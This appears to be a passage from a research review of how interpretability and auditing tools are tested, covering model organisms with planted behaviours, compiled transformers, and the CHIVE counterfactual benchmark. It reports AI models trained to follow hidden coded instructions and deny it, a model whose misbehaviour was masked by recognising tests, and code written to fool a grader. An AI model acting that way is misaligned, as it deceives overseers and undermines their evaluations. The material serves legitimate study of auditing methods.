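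This damage can distort a comparison of auditing methods. When asked to explain its decision, one of the released models gave no reason, while the retrained version gave one. Pando's black-box baseline consists of asking the model for a reason, so a model that has lost the ability to explain itself can make that baseline look weaker. The way the models were built may also partly explain the logit lens's poor results on Pando, because the logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality improved most.

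The same pattern appeared in 19 of the Lottery's OLMo models, where the logit lens did better on models with more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Damage of this kind makes a tool look worse, while the traces of narrow training make it look better, so a badly built model can mislead in either direction. The correlation doesn't prove that damage was the cause, and with only three behaviours it could partly reflect differences between them.

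Content from training documents can also reappear in answers where it doesn't belong. AuditBench planted behaviours in Qwen models as well as in the Llama models used for its main results. The Qwen models trained on synthetic documents mentioned the fictional assistant or its fictional maker in 15.2% of answers, even though their instructions mentioned neither. In a sample of these answers, 41% were unrelated to the user's question.

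Some planted behaviours are also easily lost in further training. One version of Llama 3.3 learned to follow coded instructions hidden in a user's message and to deny it afterwards. It followed them 81% of the time and confessed in fewer than 1% of cases. After further training intended to make it honest, it confessed 59% of the time but followed the coded instructions only 8% of the time, so most of its confessions were to something it had not done. A benchmark that counted only confessions would make this training look successful. Training on 500 examples of ordinary instruction-following weakened the behaviour as much.

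### Building better test models

*The Model Organism Lottery* recommends that benchmarks test each behaviour in models made in many different ways, including distilled models and, where possible, integrated ones. It also recommends matching and reporting how often the behaviour appears, and advises against treating a result on any single model as meaningful.

Averaging a tool's score over many models reduces the effect of chance differences in training, but the average still depends on which training methods the builders include. Nobody knows which of these methods best resembles how a behaviour would arise naturally. A benchmark should also report how much a tool's score varies between training methods, because a tool that works only on models trained one way could still get a respectable average.

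Researchers disagree about mixing ordinary data into the training set. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much as possible, provided the model still learns the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* advises against adding chat data unless there is another reason for it. Its experiments used Llama 3.1 8B models trained to give biased answers to medical questions, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Adding chat data made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. After training on one dataset with a lot of formatted text, 11.1% of the models' reasoning was in bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original Llama. The models had almost no readable traces in their activations even without the chat data, so it had little to remove.

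The same researchers suggest merging the finished organism with the original model. Each weight becomes

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*(original) + *q* *W*(organism),

where *q* is between 0 and 1. If a weight is 1.0 in the original and 2.0 in the organism, then *q* = 0.8 gives 1.8. In a model that recommended more aggressive treatment for young patients, the bias was about as common at *q* = 0.8 as in the unmerged organism. At 0.6 and below, it became too rare to meet the researchers' standard. As *q* fell, the model's medical accuracy recovered from 82% to 97% of the original's.

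More natural models aren't consistently harder or easier to audit. Among 163 models with medical biases, the Jacobian lens revealed more about a racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about a gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat ability. The researchers also warn that optimising for measures of naturalness could produce models that score well without being realistic.

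Matching models on how often a behaviour appears has a similar weakness, which the Lottery paper acknowledges. Its baking behaviour consists of eight false facts. Two models could have the same overall rate even if one always repeated two of the facts and never the other six, while the other occasionally repeated each of the eight. The paper suggests that matching models on more aspects of their behaviour would give a cleaner comparison. It also matched each behaviour at only one level, so it can't show how a tool's success changes as the same behaviour becomes more common.

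None of this separates the planted behaviour from the subject of the training data. As a further control, builders could train a second model on the same number of documents about baking, in the same style but with correct facts. If a tool produced "cake" and "culinary" for both models, it would have found the topic but not the false beliefs. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues' uninformative watermark served a similar purpose for heatmaps.

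## What results on simple systems say about real models

Better controls can remove some of the artificial clues from a test model, but knowing its mechanism exactly still requires a purpose-built system. In general, the more exactly researchers know how a system works, the less it resembles the language models people use. The table is ordered roughly from the most exactly understood systems to the most natural ones.

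| Test system | Size | What researchers know | How natural it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with weights set by hand | Very small | Every weight and its purpose | Not at all |
| Compiled transformers | Up to 2.7 million parameters in TracrBench | Every variable and what each component computes | Mostly zero weights, no superposition |
| Synthetic activations | 16,384 features in 768 dimensions in SynthSAEBench | Every feature and when it is active | Partly realistic statistics, but no network |
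| Transformers trained to follow a circuit | 6 layers and 64 dimensions for InterpBench's sentence model | Which heads and MLPs do the task, approximately | Ordinary-looking weights, but only one simple task |
| Classifiers trained on data with a planted cue | Ordinary image classifiers | Which inputs an accurate model has to use | Normal training on altered data |
| Language models with a planted behaviour | About 1 to 70 billion parameters | What the model does, but not how | Real language models with narrow extra training |
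| Unmodified language models | 8 to 397 billion parameters | How often a behaviour occurs before and after an edit to the prompt | Models as people use them |

Even a large test model can be unlike the models people ordinarily use. The Pando models have about two billion parameters, but they make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, a task few people give a chatbot. Zhong and colleagues know which rule each Pando model follows, but not necessarily how the model computes it, and they don't claim that it stores the rule as a decision tree. For an unmodified model, there may not be a single correct account of the mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, lists this among the field's open questions.

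Lindner and colleagues faced this trade-off when they compressed compiled transformers. They trained only a single shared matrix. Training more parameters might have produced more realistic models, but it would also have made it easier for the models to depart from the compiled program. The sorting model departed from its program even when only that matrix was trained.

Benchmark builders accept artificial systems partly because results on real models are noisy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the usual tests on language models are too noisy to detect improvements in SAE design, and that earlier synthetic tests were too small and unrealistic to be very informative.

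### When a method fails on an easy system

Most builders of artificial tests justify them by arguing that methods that fail on easy cases will also fail on hard ones. Gupta and colleagues write that methods unable to find the circuits in InterpBench will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument about tools that fail on Pando. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models a "minimum bar" that a method should pass before anyone relies on it.

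This argument works only if the test system is at least as easy as a real model in every respect that matters to the method. A simpler system can still be harder for the method, just as a program that recognises languages by their letter frequencies may do well on a page of French but fail on a simpler, three-word French sentence.

Similarly, InterpBench models have too few features to test sparse autoencoders on, so Gupta and colleagues did not apply their argument to every method.

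An artificial system can also be harder to interpret than a real one. The very small gradients in InterpBench models may have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage, and synthetic features represented in only 100 dimensions probably overlap more than a language model's features do.

When a method fails on a simple system, the fault can lie with the method, the system or the answer key. The circuit-finding method ACDC did far worse on the compiled list-reversing program than on GPT-2 when it used signals from another input as replacements. This seems to be a direct counterexample to requiring methods to pass simple tests first, since that rule would have rejected a version that worked well on the language model. But ACDC's score on the compiled program became perfect once other researchers revised the answer key.

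When a method fails on a test network, builders can narrow down the cause by measuring whatever the method depends on, such as gradient size, in both that network and an ordinary network trained on the same task. If the two differ greatly, the failure may come from how they built the test network. Builders can also check whether another method succeeds with the same access. On Pando, for example, gradient methods succeeded, which makes the failure of the other tools more informative, although the setting suited gradients better than SAEs.

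### When a method succeeds on an easy system

Success on a simple system is weaker evidence, because real models can have difficulties that the simple system lacks. For example, TopK's success on synthetic features did not carry over to language models, and neither did ACDC's perfect scores with zero ablation on compiled programs.

An explanation can fail to carry over even within a single network. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to predict which bracket closes which in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the numbers that determine where the second layer attends, a common step in interpreting a model.

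A simplified model that kept only four dimensions of these numbers made almost the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was right nearly every time, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Another simplification, in which each position attends only to the highest-scoring position, did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time. A researcher relying on the first simplification would therefore underestimate how well the original handles new inputs, while one relying on the second would overestimate it.

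Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that they trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. They tested explanations of one network rather than methods, so their results bear only indirectly on benchmarks. But moving from a test system to a language model changes the network, the data and the task at once, so there are even more ways for such gaps to arise.

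Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state the conditions under which they expect a result to hold. For example, if changing some activations makes a model refuse harmful requests, this supports the claim that the change affects refusal on the kinds of prompts tested. The model might still comply with a harmful request if someone invents a new way to get around its safety training.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

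Karvonen and colleagues introduced CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) in August 2026. It avoids the problem of artificial test models by using ordinary ones. It searches for unexpected behaviours in their responses, mostly to prompts from real conversations, and measures what changes those behaviours.

For example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain some code containing this function:

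```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

With a `max` of 10 and a `min` of 2, the function picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so it returns a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma described the range as if `max` were the upper limit. When the two parameters were called `a` and `b` instead, it made this mistake only once in 30 responses, so the names were causing most of the errors.

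CHIVE finds such cases in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, looks for an unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them, and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to test possible causes. After each edit, the model answers another 30 times, and a separate language model uses the question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
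4. A language model judges whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, because the agent's explanation may be partly wrong. From these effects they write claims that a particular edit changes the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, count it as false if the change was at most 15, and discard it otherwise.

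These margins allow for chance. With 30 responses, the standard error is about 9 points for a rate near 50% and about 13 points for the difference between two such rates, so chance alone would rarely produce a change of 50 points.

They also removed claims if the cause was vague, a second agent could not reproduce the effect, or the edit changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma. The false ones are not easy to dismiss, because each describes an edit that the agent thought was worth testing.

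### Three tools against the transcript

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether interpretability tools help predict the effects of the edits. Another language model, the predictor, reads the conversation and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It can also query one tool up to five times. The tools are activation oracles, SAEs and a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences. All three had helped in earlier tests on fine-tuned models.

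The predictor may read activations but may not change them or edit the prompt, because doing either would let it run something close to the experiment it has to predict. The table gives the AUROC on the claims about Gemma.

| Predictor | Transcript alone | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
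| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same when Karvonen and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B instead of Gemma, and when they varied how many times the predictor could consult a tool. They also ran Claude Fable 5 overnight to improve each tool's instructions and settings, but this did not help either.

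The tools did affect the predictions. In an earlier run, the model Gemma recommended for a chatbot couldn't generate text. The predictor estimated the probability that Gemma would change this recommendation if reminded that a chatbot has to reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that can't, so the predictor lowered its estimate from 50% to 25%. This was a change in the right direction, because the reminder had no effect.

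In another case, a user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a streaming site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor lowered its confidence that the default setting mattered from 56% to 32%. But changing the default stopped Gemma from choosing that channel.

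Overall, the autoencoder made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but both were already in the transcript the predictor received. The descriptions stated that one caused the other for only three of the 479 true claims that Karvonen and colleagues checked.

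The same tools may have done better on fine-tuned models because an auditor looking for a secret word, for example, can search the model's activations for concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are caused by something in the prompt, so the auditor has to work out which of many visible details matters. Success on planted behaviours therefore may not carry over to natural ones.

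CHIVE probably favours methods that read the transcript, though. A language model proposed the causes after reading the prompts and answers, so the test contains mostly causes that such a reader can think of. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result without their quality filters, but the claims the filters had removed came from the same language model. CHIVE also can't grade a circuit, because it measures which parts of a prompt matter rather than how the network uses them.

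### Why the tools may still be useful

Anyone who can edit a prompt and rerun the model can find CHIVE's answers. People need interpretability tools most when they can't check the answer this way. Karvonen and colleagues argue that any test with checkable answers can only be a proxy for such cases.

In a blog post, Karvonen and colleagues describe two differences between their test and the way Anthropic uses these tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. First, most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. System cards cover more complicated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may be represented more clearly in the activations.

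Second, system cards often include claims about what a model believed. Learning that a model knew its code was concealing misbehaviour is useful even if that knowledge didn't cause the behaviour. But such claims often also imply that the belief caused the behaviour. For example, finding that a model considered a forbidden shortcut legitimate is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have taken the shortcut without that belief. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive. They add that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tools contributed.

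In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers calls CHIVE a fair test and says the result lowered their opinion of the tools. But they expect the tools to help more where behaviour is difficult to study. For example, a model might avoid harming someone only because it suspects a test, without saying so. To check this by editing the prompt, researchers would have to write a convincing scenario in which the model could do serious harm, which is hard. A model might also recognise flaws in an answer that are too subtle for people to notice.

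The tools might also be more useful for suggesting explanations than for choosing between them, but Karvonen and colleagues doubt that such suggestions help much with a specific behaviour. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour, and described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models. In every case, each model included the right cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. However, there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes.

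Caution is also needed because all three tools read activations, and the link between a cause and a behaviour might be visible only in the weights or the circuit. If the link is in the activations, better tools might still find it.

### Contrived models or natural problems

Researchers disagree about whether to develop interpretability methods on models built for the purpose or on problems that arise naturally. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team favours natural problems. It argues that toy models, very small language models and model organisms differ so much from the most advanced models that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. The team doesn't reject such projects, but wants a stronger case for them.

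The team's main example is a problem Anthropic had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

Here a simple white-box method helped with a real problem in an advanced model. But as is usual with natural problems, nobody knows the true rate. The team acknowledges that the direction could have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it might have caused some of what they observed. They consider this unlikely, but knowing the ground truth would have settled the question.

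The DeepMind team also regrets spending much of 2024 on SAEs without testing them on practical tasks. The team could infer little about whether SAEs were useful from lower reconstruction error. It learned more by testing specific predictions. For example, it predicted that classifiers built on SAE latents would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. But practical tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes that it should lie could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

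Supporters of constructed models reply that today's natural problems are also only stand-ins for future ones. Future models may be expensive to test, aware of their situation and able to deceive their testers. Builders can give a model some of these properties now. For example, prefilling a model's answer often gets it to reveal a secret, but more capable models may recognise the trick. Builders could train a model to recognise it and then compare prefilling with white-box tools. Their ranking might be the opposite of what it is on ordinary models.

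The two sides are closer than they first appear. The DeepMind team welcomes model organisms designed to show one specific safety-relevant property, but is less enthusiastic about trying to build a general model of a misaligned future AI. Supporters of constructed models accept that open-ended exploration works better on real models.

Some people who have built collections of deceptive test models found the models too simple for the results to carry over to advanced AI. They still think the approach is worthwhile and argue that using a variety of models can make up for a lack of realism, just as people trust a vaccine because it worked on thousands of different volunteers, even if no volunteer was exactly like them.

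This argument holds only if the test models don't all differ from real ones in the same way. A thousand model organisms with different goals could still all carry the same traces of narrow fine-tuning. *The Model Organism Lottery* found that results depend strongly on the training method, so builders need to vary the method as well as the behaviour.

Training experiments give some evidence in favour of natural data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on CHIVE's claims about its own behaviour, then tested it on planted hints. In one test, users described a dispute and said who they thought was to blame. Qwen had to say whether its answer would change without that opinion.

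Before training, the model always said yes. Afterwards, it said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. On multiple-choice questions with planted hints, the gap was smaller, at 83% and 53%. An earlier training method that Karvonen and colleagues cite gained 35 points on planted hints but only 2 on a broader set of questions. These results come from different methods and concern training rather than benchmarks, so they only weakly suggest that lessons carry over better from natural settings to contrived ones than the reverse.

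A direct test would run the same tools on planted and natural behaviours and compare how the tools rank on each. CHIVE can't provide that comparison yet, because Opus and GPT-5.5 predicted about as well from the transcript alone as they did with any of the three tools.
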